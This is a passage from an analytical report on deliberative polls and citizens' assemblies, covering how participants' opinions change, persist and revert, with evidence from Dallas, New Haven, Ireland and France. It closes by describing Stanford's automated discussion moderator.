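Both outcomes contain the same four numbers, so they have the same average, 5, and the same spread. In the first, everyone has moved toward the middle, and the most sceptical person is still the most sceptical. In the second, Ines has become a supporter and Omar an opponent.

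The measure is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Four people make six pairs. In the first outcome, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, Ines overtakes Joel and Omar, and Mina overtakes Omar. Three pairs keep their order and three reverse it, so τ is 0. A lower τ means more mixing. If everybody moves up by one point, τ stays at 1.

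The researchers applied this to the two polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on safety and governance in virtual-reality spaces, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and a control group of 6,101. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,094. Participants met in small video groups with an automated moderator.

| | Questions | Typical τ, participants | Typical τ, control group | Questions with more mixing among participants |
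|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 |
| 2023 | 44 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 |

Deliberation slightly increased mixing on almost every question. In the control group, which only answered the survey twice, about 35 pairs in every 100 swapped places (τ = 0.296), compared with about 38 among people who deliberated (τ = 0.248). In 2023 the figures were roughly 31 and 34. Most of the reshuffling therefore also occurred without deliberation, which added about three pairs in every hundred. Few people hold settled views about moderators in virtual reality, which may be why the control groups' answers changed so much.

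The spread of opinion changed less consistently. In the 2022 control group it fell on nearly every question, but among participants it rose on 28 of the 71. In 2023 it rose among participants on only 4 of 44. Participants came to disagree more on some questions and less on others, which fits a 2023 review of eighty papers by Caluwaerts and colleagues. *Beyond Polarization* cites the review as finding that about as many papers reported more polarization after deliberation as reported less.

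The researchers interpret mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting together toward the average. That is plausible, but mixing could also come from differences between rooms. In AmericaSpeaks, people's final views depended on the table where they happened to sit. If one room talks its members into a proposal and another talks its members out of it, people from the two rooms will swap places, and τ will fall. Comparing the mixing within rooms with the mixing between them would show how much of the effect comes from which room people happened to be in.

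### Agreeing what the dispute is about

Camps can also make progress without moving closer on the answer, by agreeing on what the choice is about. List and colleagues call this *meta-agreement*.

Coal power is cheap and dirty, natural gas costs more and is cleaner, and wind (in their example) costs the most and is the cleanest. Anyone who sees the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment can put the options in the order coal, gas, wind. A person's ranking fits this order, or is *single-peaked* on it, if she likes the other options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. As with the spending levels in the earlier example, a ranking that puts the middle option last, such as wind, coal, gas, doesn't fit.

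Now suppose three voters start with these rankings, and only the third changes hers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | coal, gas, wind | coal, gas, wind |
| Second voter | gas, wind, coal | gas, wind, coal |
| Third voter | wind, coal, gas | wind, gas, coal |

Before the change, two of the three voters prefer coal to gas, two prefer gas to wind, and two prefer wind to coal. These majority preferences form a cycle, so any option would lose to some other. This is Condorcet's paradox. After the change, all three rankings fit a line running from coal through gas to wind, and gas beats each of the others by two votes to one. Yet the voters are no closer to agreeing on the best option, since each still has a different favourite.

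List and colleagues measured agreement on the answer by squaring the share of people who put each option first and adding the squares. The result is 1 if everyone has the same favourite. In the example, it is (1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 1/3 both before and after, while the share of voters whose rankings fit a common order rises from two thirds to 1.

Something similar happened in a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants ranked four ways for towns to share property-tax revenue, from full local control to a state requirement. The share of participants whose rankings fit a common order rose from 52 to 80 per cent, so in the words of List and colleagues, they came "to agree about what they are disagreeing about". Many people changed their favourite, and the number who most wanted voluntary agreements between towns rose from 14 to 51. But agreement on the answer barely moved,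 from 0.318 to 0.308. That measure rose on only four of the 13 issues studied across nine polls.

Discussion has the weakest effect where camps are already entrenched. The share of people whose rankings fit a common order rose by an average of 14 percentage points on seven obscure policy questions, but fell by less than one point on the three best-known issues (the British monarchy, an Australian republic and New Haven's airport). List and colleagues suggest that people had already sorted out what was at stake on familiar issues. That may be right, but the shares on those issues started at between 65 and 83 per cent, so they could still have risen. Discussion of immigration or health care in the United States would presumably produce results more like those for the monarchy than those for an obscure question such as the sharing of property taxes.

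### When convictions harden

Encounters between opponents sometimes harden their views. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that in a 2011 study by the communication scholar Magdalena Wojcieszak, participants with extreme views became even more extreme on a set of questions. An average over several questions can detect hardening that the Dallas comparison of people at 0 and 10 would miss, because someone who already answers 10 to a single question cannot go higher.

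Discussion can also harden opposing camps by making people more willing to act on their views, even if the views themselves don't change. In moderated discussions of the rights of sexual minorities in Poland, with 182 participants, disagreement seems to have made those with extreme views more willing to take political action.

The wording of a moral question can affect whether discussion drives opposing camps apart. In *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions*, Price, Nir and Cappella randomly assigned discussion groups to one of two descriptions of the issue. One referred to "homosexual marriage" and special rights, the other to civil unions and equal rights. The marriage wording tended to polarize the discussions along ideological lines. Both liberal and conservative groups seemed to find their opponents' wording more provocative, and they made more statements in response to it. But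 they also expressed more ambivalence, so the provocation did not simply make them more certain. If wording can decide whether liberals and conservatives move apart, the direction of a group's reflection depends partly on who writes the agenda.

The parties moved significantly closer on all five immigration proposals, and immigration is a moral issue for many Americans, so we can't simply conclude that people compromise on practical questions but not on moral ones. Still, those proposals concerned visas, aid and legal procedures, where people can reconsider their views in light of facts and practical consequences. None of the 26 proposals dealt with abortion or same-sex marriage, on which opponents may agree about the consequences and still disagree about what is right. A poll on one of those subjects, with a control group and separate questions about values, would be a much harder test of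 whether discussion brings opposing camps closer.

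## What causes the change, and does it last?

If the two camps came closer in such a poll on abortion, the two surveys might not show why. The participants might have found one another's arguments convincing. But they might also have been tired by Sunday, or liked the moderator and guessed what she thought, or given way to the most confident person in the room.

Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argues in *Change for the Better?* that changes in people's opinions justify holding more of these events only if they happen in the way deliberative theory describes, mainly through people weighing reasons. The usual argument for more events relies only on deliberation being attractive in theory and changing opinions in practice. According to Neblo, the events waste money if the real causes have no moral significance, and they make existing inequalities worse if the causes include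 conformity and social power.

### Reading, listening and talking

The New Haven poll on property taxes was also an experiment to separate the effects of a deliberative poll's parts. Half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue first and expanding the local airport second, while the other half took the issues in the opposite order (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). Midway through, everyone had received the invitation and the booklet and had chatted with other participants, but only one half had formally discussed revenue sharing. The difference between the halves at that point estimates the effect of the formal discussion.

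The discussions caused most of the change in attitudes on revenue sharing, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials. They had a smaller effect on the airport issue, probably because participants had already heard a lot about it.

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, seem to have found the opposite in a study of an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental question. The jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion phase. Goodin and Niemeyer think that much of the important deliberation happens in people's heads as they take in the evidence, and that theorists have put too much weight on talk.

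Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counted as information.

| | New Haven poll | Australian jury |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as information | Booklet, alongside the invitation and informal talk | A whole phase of the jury's proceedings |
| Counted as deliberation | Formal sessions on the issue | Formal discussion phase |
| Comparison | Random halves that took the issues in opposite order | The same jurors in different phases |
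| Larger change | Formal sessions | Information phase |

Juries usually hear witnesses during the information phase, whereas participants in deliberative polls question experts during the formal sessions. Listening to an expert would then count as information in Australia and as deliberation in New Haven. If live testimony changes a lot of minds and a booklet at home changes few, we should expect both results. The Michigan trial on dementia research also fits this explanation, since people who only received the experts' slides by post mostly didn't change their answers. Researchers who run deliberative polls also cite an experiment by Justin Sandefur and colleagues as evidence that information alone changes little, but that again depends on what the information was and how people received it.

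Neither study can settle how much talking adds to listening. J-PAL reports that the New Haven poll had only 133 participants, so each half had about 66. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages of the two halves could easily differ by 0.04 by chance, and occasionally by 0.09. A difference of 0.09 is about how far the average small group moved in the 21 polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed. Adjusting for people's starting views would reduce this noise but not remove it. The Australian study followed a single jury. Its jurors also knew that a discussion was coming, which may have made them think harder about the evidence than they would have alone.

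In the missing experiment, everyone would hear the same experts. A random half would then discuss what they had heard, while the rest spent the same time thinking or writing alone.

### Talk without experts or a booklet

In Neblo's own study, by contrast, the groups had almost nothing except talk. In 1995 he recruited 270 students at six universities in the American Midwest. The students at each university lived together and knew one another well. He put them in groups of five, without a moderator, and asked each group to agree on a position on affirmative action, gay people serving in the armed forces, and a flat tax. Each student answered the same questions alone about five weeks before the discussion and again about five weeks after it.

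Opinion on affirmative action, which gives some preference to minority applicants, moved a long way.

| Position on affirmative action | Students before | Students five weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Always illegitimate | 113 | 68 |
| Legitimate only to widen the pool of applicants | 104 | 97 |
| Sometimes legitimate, if merit matters most | 41 | 92 |
| A priority, to balance the workforce | 12 | 13 |

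The recordings suggest why some views changed more than others. Students who rejected affirmative action altogether nearly always began by attacking quotas, and the others could easily show that the two middle positions didn't involve quotas. Many opponents then had little left to say. The number of students who wanted to exclude gay people from the armed forces fell from 55 to 33, and the most effective argument compared admitting them to President Truman's desegregation of the army. Views on the flat tax hardly changed. Students felt they knew too little about it, and more than a third of the groups confused a flatter tax with a simpler one.

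So students can change one another's minds without experts, at least on questions where they already know enough to argue. Neblo did not randomly assign the comparison group, because he could not break up the houses, but its members' answers changed much less over the same period.

Neblo also found that students' ideology strongly predicted their views on affirmative action before the discussions, but that its estimated effect was about three quarters smaller afterwards. He had predicted this, and thinks the discussions led students to ask what the group ought to do instead of what they personally preferred. But Fishkin and Luskin count it as a success when values and beliefs predict attitudes *better* after deliberation, and they usually find that in their polls. The change in this link is not much of a test of good reasoning if a change in either direction counts as success. A sceptic could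 say that ideology mattered less in Neblo's study because students had gone along with their housemates.

His data on prejudice are more useful here because the theory makes a more specific prediction about it. If discussion filters out reasons that nobody can defend in public, people who dislike a group should move toward the views of people who don't, whose own views should stay the same. On affirmative action, students who felt cold toward black people moved as predicted. On gay people in the armed forces, students at both ends moved toward each other, which looks more like ordinary compromise.

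### Whose arguments, and how good?

The most detailed record of who persuaded whom comes from an online deliberative poll held in January 2004, during the American presidential primaries. Participants talked in small groups for five one-hour sessions, by voice and without seeing one another. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, analyzed 75 hours of transcripts from 264 of them. Software and human coders identified the speaker and addressee of each of 2,332 relevant statements, and the coders rated how well the speaker justified each one, from no justification to a sophisticated one.

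People gave some justification in 89 per cent of the statements they addressed to one person, compared with 69 per cent of those they addressed to the whole group. For each participant, Westwood counted the justified statements from more liberal and more conservative peers, and compared these counts with the change in the participant's own views on a five-point scale.

| Issue | Shift per argument from a more liberal peer | Shift per argument from a more conservative peer |
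|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 0.22 liberal | 0.07 conservative |
| Farm and industry subsidies | 0.34 liberal | 0.06 conservative |
| Free trade | 0.21 liberal | 0.10 conservative |
| Protecting existing jobs | 0.32 liberal | 0.02 conservative |

Every estimate except the last is statistically significant. Gains in knowledge did not predict changes of opinion, and participants did not consistently move toward their group or toward extremes. Westwood concludes that most of the change comes from individuals persuading one another.

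Careless answers could produce part of this pattern, as they could among the Dallas partisans who started at the ends of the scale. Someone who starts at the most conservative point can only receive arguments from more liberal peers and can only move in a liberal direction. Westwood controlled for party and for how far each person started from the group's median, but not for which side of the median they started on. Also controlling for each person's starting position would show how much of the effect remains.

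The statements addressed to individuals also look too few to explain most of the change. Participants made 821 of them, or about three per person over the five hours, which is less than one per session. Even at the largest estimated effect, 0.34 points per statement, they would shift a person by only about 0.2 points per session. Yet about half the participants moved by at least a full point on each of these issues. Arguments that people overheard may account for some of the rest.

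The data also don't show that better arguments persuade more. Westwood found no significant difference between weakly and strongly justified statements, but says he had too few statements of some kinds to tell. Speakers chose whom to address, and they may have picked people who already seemed unsure.

Neblo looked instead at the listener's opinion of the speaker. He had asked the students to name their friends, the people they trusted, the people they spent most time with, and the people whose opinions they respected even when they disagreed. Only respect predicted whose views a student moved toward. On affirmative action and the armed forces, the final views of respected group members predicted a student's final view more strongly than the student's own starting view did. This link was stronger in groups that had better discussions. That is roughly what one would hope for, but two students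 in the same discussion could also reach the same view without influencing each other.

The flat tax discussions were less encouraging. Students with dominant personalities had a lot of influence on their groups' decisions about the flat tax but little on the other two issues, while students from racial minorities had less influence than others in the flat tax discussions. Neblo suggests that confident people sway a group when its members lack the knowledge to challenge their claims. He noticed the difference in quality between the discussions only afterwards, and three issues are too few to establish a rule, but the same problem could plausibly arise with other technical subjects.

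### Ten months after Dallas

The best evidence on how long the changes last comes from America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues repeated the policy questions in July 2020, and 491 of the 523 participants answered.

| Issue area | Shift over the weekend | Distance from the starting point in July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 1.17 left | 0.34 left |
| Foreign policy | 1.00 left | 0.16 left |
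| Health care | 0.23 left | 0.22 left |
| Environment | 0.13 left | 0.07 right |
| Economy | 0.53 right | 0.07 right |
| All 26 proposals | 0.27 left | 0.09 left |

The overall score was back at 4.05, close to where it had started. About a third of the shift seems to have survived, but the control group had lived through the same ten months. The share that the event itself can claim is

share retained = (Pₗ − Cₗ) / (Pₛ − Cₛ)

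where P is the participants' change from their starting point, C is the control group's, and the small letters stand for the later survey (l) and the survey straight after the event (s). Take immigration, and suppose the control group had stayed still over the weekend. If it was still in the same place in July, the participants had kept 0.34 of 1.17 points, or 29 per cent. If it had also drifted 0.34 points left by then, they had kept nothing.

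Fishkin and colleagues report that the lasting effects on policy views seem to disappear when they compare participants with the control group. The warmer feelings toward the other party faded similarly. A small lasting effect is still possible. If the control group's answers varied about as much as the participants', the margin of error on the overall comparison is roughly 0.09 points either way, a third of the original shift.

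### Voting and engagement

Other differences between participants and the control group remained a year later. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. In the control group the gap was 4 points. Participants were also more likely to say they would vote (91 per cent, compared with 86 per cent of the control group).

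Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. That last difference first appeared the following July, not straight after the weekend, so participants seem to have kept learning on their own.

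The weekend's effect was smaller than the 28-point gap, because participants were already more liberal than the control group, with relatively more Democrats and fewer Republicans. To account for this, the researchers modelled voting from the control group's characteristics and starting opinions, then applied the model to the participants. It predicted their votes well, except that people with middling policy scores favoured Biden more than expected. When the researchers analysed how the weekend might have affected votes, the shift in policy views accounted for an increase of only about 2 percentage points in the probability of choosing Biden, or 6 among those with middling scores. Most of the raw difference is still unexplained.

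The evidence on turnout is more consistent. The raw difference in the intention to vote was 5 percentage points. Increases of about 2.5 points came through following the campaign, 1.2 through confidence in one's own opinions and 0.9 through political knowledge. But these estimates assume that no unmeasured trait makes people both follow campaigns and vote, and an interest in politics obviously does.

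### Two readings of reversion

*Reversion*, the return of views toward their starting point, has two plausible explanations. Participants may have reached a considered view and then gradually lost it in ordinary life. Or they may have held the view only because of the setting, where strangers were friendly and everyone was expected to be reasonable, and lost it when they went home.

Fishkin and colleagues assume the first explanation, that people forget arguments, go back to their usual friends and media, and hear one side of the news, in this case during an unusually bitter campaign. They add that reversion doesn't undermine the main purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to find out what the public thinks while the competing arguments are fresh in mind. That is a fair defence of the poll as advice to a government, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether Sunday's view or the following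 July's is closer to the full-consideration attitude.

The explanations do predict different things.

| Evidence | If ordinary life wore the view away | If the setting produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gradual reversion, faster during a campaign | Mostly within days of going home |
| Issues that nobody mentions afterwards | The view lasts | The view reverts anyway |
| People who go home to politically mixed company | They revert less | They revert about as much as others |
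| Rereading the arguments alone | Restores much of the view | Makes little difference |

The evidence on timing slightly favours the first explanation. Neblo's students still held their new views after five weeks, and much of the change in the Michigan trial was present after a month, so people don't always revert soon after deliberation ends. Nobody can say whether participants in Dallas did, because the researchers asked no policy questions between the last day of the event and the following July. A follow-up on an obscure subject such as revenue sharing would be especially useful. No campaign was pressing people in New Haven to change their minds back about property taxes, so it would be hard to blame politics if they did.

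The link between views and votes points weakly in the other direction. Participants' policy scores predicted their votes more strongly than the control group's did, but the extra predictive strength was smallest for the scores from the Sunday of the event. It was 0.78 for those scores, 0.92 for the scores from before the event and 1.08 for those from July. If the weekend had revealed what participants really thought, one might expect the Sunday figure to be the largest. The differences are well within the margin of error, though, and the July survey had the advantage of being closest to the election.

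Some participants may have returned to their earlier views because they reconsidered, not because the effect of deliberation wore off or was never real. By July 2020 the country was in a pandemic, and a participant could have changed her mind again about immigration or trade for reasons she would defend. A follow-up survey could ask people to give the best arguments on both sides and then explain their answer. This would help distinguish participants who remember the arguments from Dallas and now reject them from those who can't recall them and probably reverted for that reason.

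Researchers could also check whether people who return to their old opinions keep any improvement in their reasoning. Niemeyer's *How Deliberation Happens* presents a method for measuring how far citizens reason together, which researchers could apply before an event, just after it and a year later.

Niemeyer also argues that people reason poorly alone and much better in groups. If he is right, a view could depend on the setting and still be the better view, just as a student may solve a problem in class but not at home. Reversion would then show that the participant needs others to contradict her to think well, and there would be no special reason to treat her July answer, which she gave alone after months of one-sided news, as what she really believes.

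## What happens when a group must reach a decision?

Members of a citizens' assembly, unlike participants in a deliberative poll, have to settle on a recommendation. They also spend far longer on the process. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform met roughly every other weekend for a year, according to ParticipateDB's *British Columbia Citizens’ Assembly on Electoral Reform*. Amy Lang describes how its members learned about voting systems, held public hearings and then deliberated on which system to recommend. Annabel Rixen notes that they also identified the values a voting system should reflect.

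Several of these differences could change where views end up. Members go home between weekends, so family, friends and the news can sway a new opinion before the final vote. Drafting and repeated votes show everyone what the others think, which may bring back the social comparison that organizers of deliberative polls try to suppress. Members who expect a government to act on their advice may think harder, or they may feel bound to recommend something bold. Some members also usually have to give way for the group to agree.

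### Agreeing on a number

The pressure to agree is easiest to study in very small groups. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on the audiences of two conferences, 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. For each scenario, participants rated how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. One scenario was an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. In another, parents smother their crying baby because soldiers would otherwise find and kill the whole family. Between 34 and 56 per cent of people chose 0 or 10, depending on the scenario.

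Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. In Buenos Aires, participants rated each action again in private afterwards.

Groups that started closer together agreed more often. Navajas and colleagues also found that evenly spaced groups agreed more often, so a group at 0, 5 and 10 would be more likely to agree than one at 0, 9 and 10. This supports the idea that groups rely on a mediator, since the person at 5 can talk to both sides. If groups settled disputes by majority, the second group should agree more often, because two of its members nearly agree already. Agreement was also more likely when the middle member was confident and the others were not, and low confidence mattered most in the member who most disapproved of the action. The middle member's first rating had the most influence on the group's answer.

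Private opinions changed as well. In groups that agreed, for each extra point in one extreme member's starting rating, the other extreme member's final private rating was about a third of a point higher. This link was close to zero in groups that failed to agree and among 98 students who rated the scenarios twice without discussing them.

In Keshmirian and colleagues' trolley problems, by contrast, private judgments stayed the same on average, but judgments can converge without changing the average. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports that people's private ratings of moral dilemmas became much less spread out after group deliberation. In deliberative polls, where nobody has to agree, the spread fell only slightly.

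Nobody assigned the groups in Buenos Aires to agree or disagree, and the presenters told them that neither outcome had any advantage. The groups that agreed may have contained more persuadable people. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what predicts agreement than of how the need to agree affects people. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask some groups for a joint answer and let others just talk.

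Agreement did not always mean moderation either. The average rating became more extreme in 41.1 per cent of the discussions and less extreme in 42.5 per cent. Moves toward the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points against 1.11 for moves toward the extremes, so the overall shift was about 0.18 points toward the middle of an 11-point scale. On a 0-to-1 scale, that is very close to the average shift of 0.022 in the 21 deliberative polls.

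The middle member's influence explains how agreement can polarize a group. If three members start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but a group that follows its middle member will end up near 9. If larger assemblies work similarly, their conclusions will depend heavily on which member holds the middle position, and therefore on who agreed to attend.

### Four assemblies

| Assembly | Members and length | Votes | What followed |
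|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, electoral reform, 2004 | 160, about a year | 146 to 7 for a new voting system | 58% of voters in favour in 2005, 38% in 2009 |
| Ireland, abortion, 2016–2017 | 99, five weekends | 79 to 12 against keeping the constitutional ban in full | 66% of voters for removing the ban in 2018 |
| France, climate, 2019–2020 | About 160, seven sessions | 149 measures approved | President Macron committed himself to 146, but did not pass them on unfiltered |
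| France, end of life, 2022–2023 | 184, nine sessions | About three quarters for some form of assisted dying | Parliament passed a law in July 2026 |

Ireland has the best record of how assembly members' views changed. Since 1983, the Eighth Amendment to its constitution had recognized an unborn child's right to life, which amounted to a ban on abortion. For *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (2020), Farrell, Suiter and colleagues surveyed the members at the start and end of each weekend. The assembly's secretariat, which partly funded the research, did not let them ask about abortion until the third weekend.

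| "The current constitutional position on abortion should remain as it is" | Start of third weekend | End of fifth weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 55 (62%) | 75 (86%) |
| Neither | 25 (28%) | 4 (5%) |
| Agree | 8 (9%) | 5 (6%) |

The shift came mainly from undecided members and was statistically significant among the 74 people who answered both times. The surveys could have missed an earlier shift, but probably not a large one. From the first morning, Farrell and colleagues asked whether the constitution in general should change, a question that is only a rough substitute for the one on abortion. The average answer rose from 3.63 to 3.75 on a five-point scale by the start of the third weekend, then to 4.05 by the end of the fifth.

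An assembly that leaned liberal became more liberal, as Sunstein's law of group polarization predicts. The same shift would have occurred if undecided people had found the evidence convincing, and Farrell and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

Members' own accounts somewhat support the second. In The Irish Times' *Why did Citizens’ Assembly take liberal view on abortion?*, a truck driver said that abortion was already happening, whatever people thought of it. Another member said it had become apparent that only women with the money to travel to Britain could get one. These are beliefs about what the ban did, combined with a concern for fairness that the members may have had all along. Neither member described coming to value unborn life less. But people don't always know what changed their minds, and two interviews are too few to represent 99 members.

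There is much less evidence on the French climate convention. *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (Fabre, Apouey and colleagues, 2021) compares answers from the first session with answers three months later, but could do so for only 28 members. On a typical policy, 46 per cent of them changed their answer and 13 per cent switched between approval and disapproval. Average approval of six policies rose by 8 percentage points, mostly because support for building denser cities went from 28 to 60 per cent. In a group this small, each person accounts for about 4 percentage points of the approval for any one policy.

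For the end-of-life convention, only votes from partway through are available. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that in February 2023, 75 per cent of those voting wanted to allow some form of assisted dying and 19 per cent did not. By March, opposition had grown to 23 per cent. The increase was about six people, and attendance varied, so it may mean nothing. But it does at least show that the majority was not steadily winning over the minority.

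### What a final vote measures

The end-of-life convention shows why a vote on a joint report is a poor measure of what members think. CESE's *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), a summary by the consultative council that hosted the convention, puts final opposition to assisted dying at 23.2 per cent. Yet 92 per cent of members voted to adopt the report and 3 per cent voted against, so many opponents of assisted dying must have voted for a report that recommended it.

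They had good reasons to, because the report set out the minority's objections and also contained 67 proposals on matters such as palliative care and the training of health workers. A member later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that 184 citizens could not possibly agree on a single position on assisted dying. The citizens had agreed on a fair description of their disagreement, which is a little like the meta-agreement that List and colleagues measured, but the 92 per cent figure alone would look like moral consensus.

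The supporters disagreed among themselves too. About 40 per cent of members wanted patients to be able to choose between assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the lethal substance, and euthanasia, in which somebody else administers it. Another 28 per cent wanted euthanasia only as an exception. The eventual law is closer to this second, less popular option, since it requires patients to administer the substance themselves unless they are physically unable to (Vidal's *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée* (2026)). The lower house passed it by 291 votes to 241 after the Senate had rejected it three times (Atlasinfo's *Fin de vie*), and the Constitutional Council upheld it with reservations in August (RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026)).

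The climate convention's organizers seem to have left less room for dissent. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, by researchers who observed the debates, describes a strong emphasis on consensus. The members approved 149 measures, most by wide margins. The closest vote was on lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, which passed with 59.7 per cent. Fabre and colleagues had recorded views hardening on this proposal. Among their 28 respondents, strong supporters rose from 1 to 6 and strong opponents from 1 to 4.

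### Do voters reach the same conclusion?

A referendum after an assembly seems a natural test of the assembly's conclusions, and Ireland's is the usual example of success. The assembly voted by 64 to 36 per cent to allow abortion without restrictions early in pregnancy, and the Gazette, a British newspaper, noted that this was close to the predicted referendum result. In the referendum, 66 per cent of voters approved the change (Carnegie UK, *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland*, 2026).

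But the two votes were on different questions. Voters decided whether parliament could legislate on abortion, not what the law should allow. The closest question in the assembly was whether to keep the constitutional article in full, and 87 per cent of members voted against doing so, as The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports. On that comparison, the assembly was about 20 points more liberal than the electorate.

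The referendum result had also been fairly easy to predict without an assembly. Farrell and colleagues cite thirteen opinion polls from before the vote, in which an average of 65 per cent of respondents favoured change. They suggest that the assembly still influenced the public, since voters who knew more about it were more likely to vote Yes. But that could equally be because supporters of change took more interest in an assembly that had agreed with them.

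British Columbia's assembly proposed the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats. In a 2005 referendum, 58 per cent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 per cent that the government required. Four years later, 62 per cent voted against the same system (The Tyee, 2009). Opponents said that voters now understood its flaws, while supporters blamed misinformation. The assembly's reasoning was the same in both years, so neither result is a reliable test of its judgment.

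Even in 2005, the public's vote only loosely matched that of the assembly, where about 95 per cent had backed the proposal. Lang reports that in polls taken beforehand, only a third of the public had heard about it. Most voters had done nothing like the members' year of study. With similar study they might have agreed with the members, or they might have reached a different conclusion, because the 160 members had learned from the same teachers and persuaded one another.

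A match between an assembly and the electorate is therefore weak evidence that the assembly got anything right. Deliberation is supposed to change people's views, so an assembly that always matched the polls would add little. A mismatch is just as ambiguous, because members may have learned something or been unusual to begin with. To tell which, researchers need a record of members' views from before the first session. The British Columbia comparison lacks one, and the Irish researchers could not collect one on abortion.

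### Do climate assemblies always want stronger action?

The French convention may be only weak evidence that they do, because its members' task assumed that France should do more. According to Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention*, they had to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Their list of 149 measures was the kind of answer this task called for. Members who thought France was already doing too much could object to a measure, but they had no obvious way to recommend doing less.

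Support did not rise for every climate policy. Among the 28 members with answers from both dates, approval of smart electricity meters fell by 14 percentage points. Strong opponents of a carbon tax rose from 3 to 8, while strong supporters rose only from 1 to 2. A carbon tax had been among the most controversial policies in France, and three months of deliberation seem to have made these members warier of it. Support for taxing polluting freight, however, rose by 13 points. If these small numbers are a guide, members were distinguishing between policies rather than becoming more supportive of climate policy in general.

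Fabre and colleagues also surveyed the general public and found majority support for every convention proposal they asked about except the speed limit. They take this to confirm that the convention represented the country. It does suggest that the members' views were not fringe. But people readily approve of individual measures when they don't have to weigh the drawbacks, and the speed limit, the one proposal without majority support, has a drawback that every driver can picture.

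### Who comes, and who guides them

The convention's recruiters contacted 96,500 telephone numbers. About 11,400 people responded in some way, 4,100 were willing to take part, and 159 attended the first session. Quotas kept the group broadly similar to the population in age, sex, region and education. Yet the members trusted other people more than the public did, were somewhat more favourable to climate policies and were slightly less keen on redistribution. They also cared less about teaching children obedience. The first day may account for some of the difference in trust, because members answered the questions after the convention had begun.

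Self-selection was more visible in Ireland, where recruiters told people they would discuss abortion and turned away active campaigners. At the start of the third weekend, 9 per cent of members opposed change, compared with 23 per cent of respondents to a national poll that asked a similar question. The gap was probably there from the outset, since on the first morning only 5 per cent of members opposed changing the constitution in general, against 22 per cent of the public. Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives felt out of step with the public mood and stayed away.

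If the missing opponents had filled 14 per cent of the assembly's seats in place of ordinary members, and none had changed their minds, support for unrestricted early abortion would have fallen from 64 per cent to about 55 per cent (0.86 × 64), still a majority. This rough estimate assumes that the extra opponents would have persuaded nobody else, but persuading others is much of the point of including them.

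Recruiters can correct for opinion as well as for age and region. Britain's climate assembly did so by including attitudes to climate change among its selection criteria. Correcting for opinion requires reliable data on what the population thinks, which is harder to get than data on its age structure. Recruiters also can't correct for traits that nobody measures, such as willingness to be persuaded.

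Organizers influence an assembly in ways that are harder to measure. Irish members heard from 25 experts and reviewed 300 submissions, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*, and the organizers chose the experts. In the French climate convention, technical and legal experts contributed a lot to the proposals. None of these assemblies had a parallel group with different experts or a differently worded question, so nobody can say how much such choices affected the results.

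Even organizers working from the same instructions can run discussions differently. *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent* examined facilitators in four American cities who led discussions about HIV prevention trials. Facilitators in Chicago made 91 remarks encouraging compromise or consensus, while those in Baltimore made 18. The counts for the four cities add up to more than the reported total, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the contrast is large.

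It is also unclear whether members changed their minds because they learned things. If they did, those who knew least at the start should have changed their views the most. In Ireland, members who rated their own knowledge as low did not change more than others, but members without a university degree did. Members without a degree may have had more to learn, or may have been more willing to defer to the experts and to more educated members.

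## What changes when an AI moderates or takes part?

An AI moderator could treat every group alike, unlike the human facilitators in Chicago and Baltimore. An AI can also write the statement that a group agrees on, or replace the group and become the only partner a person talks to. The more arguments the AI supplies, the more the outcome depends on it, so we can't infer much about its influence as a conversation partner from a good record as a moderator.

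### Queues, timers and prompts

Stanford's online platform moderates the discussions in a deliberative poll. Groups of 8 to 15 people meet by video. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts everyone, and a person who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt. The group votes on when to move to the next topic, but the software usually moves it on anyway once a discussion runs 20 per cent over its allotted time.

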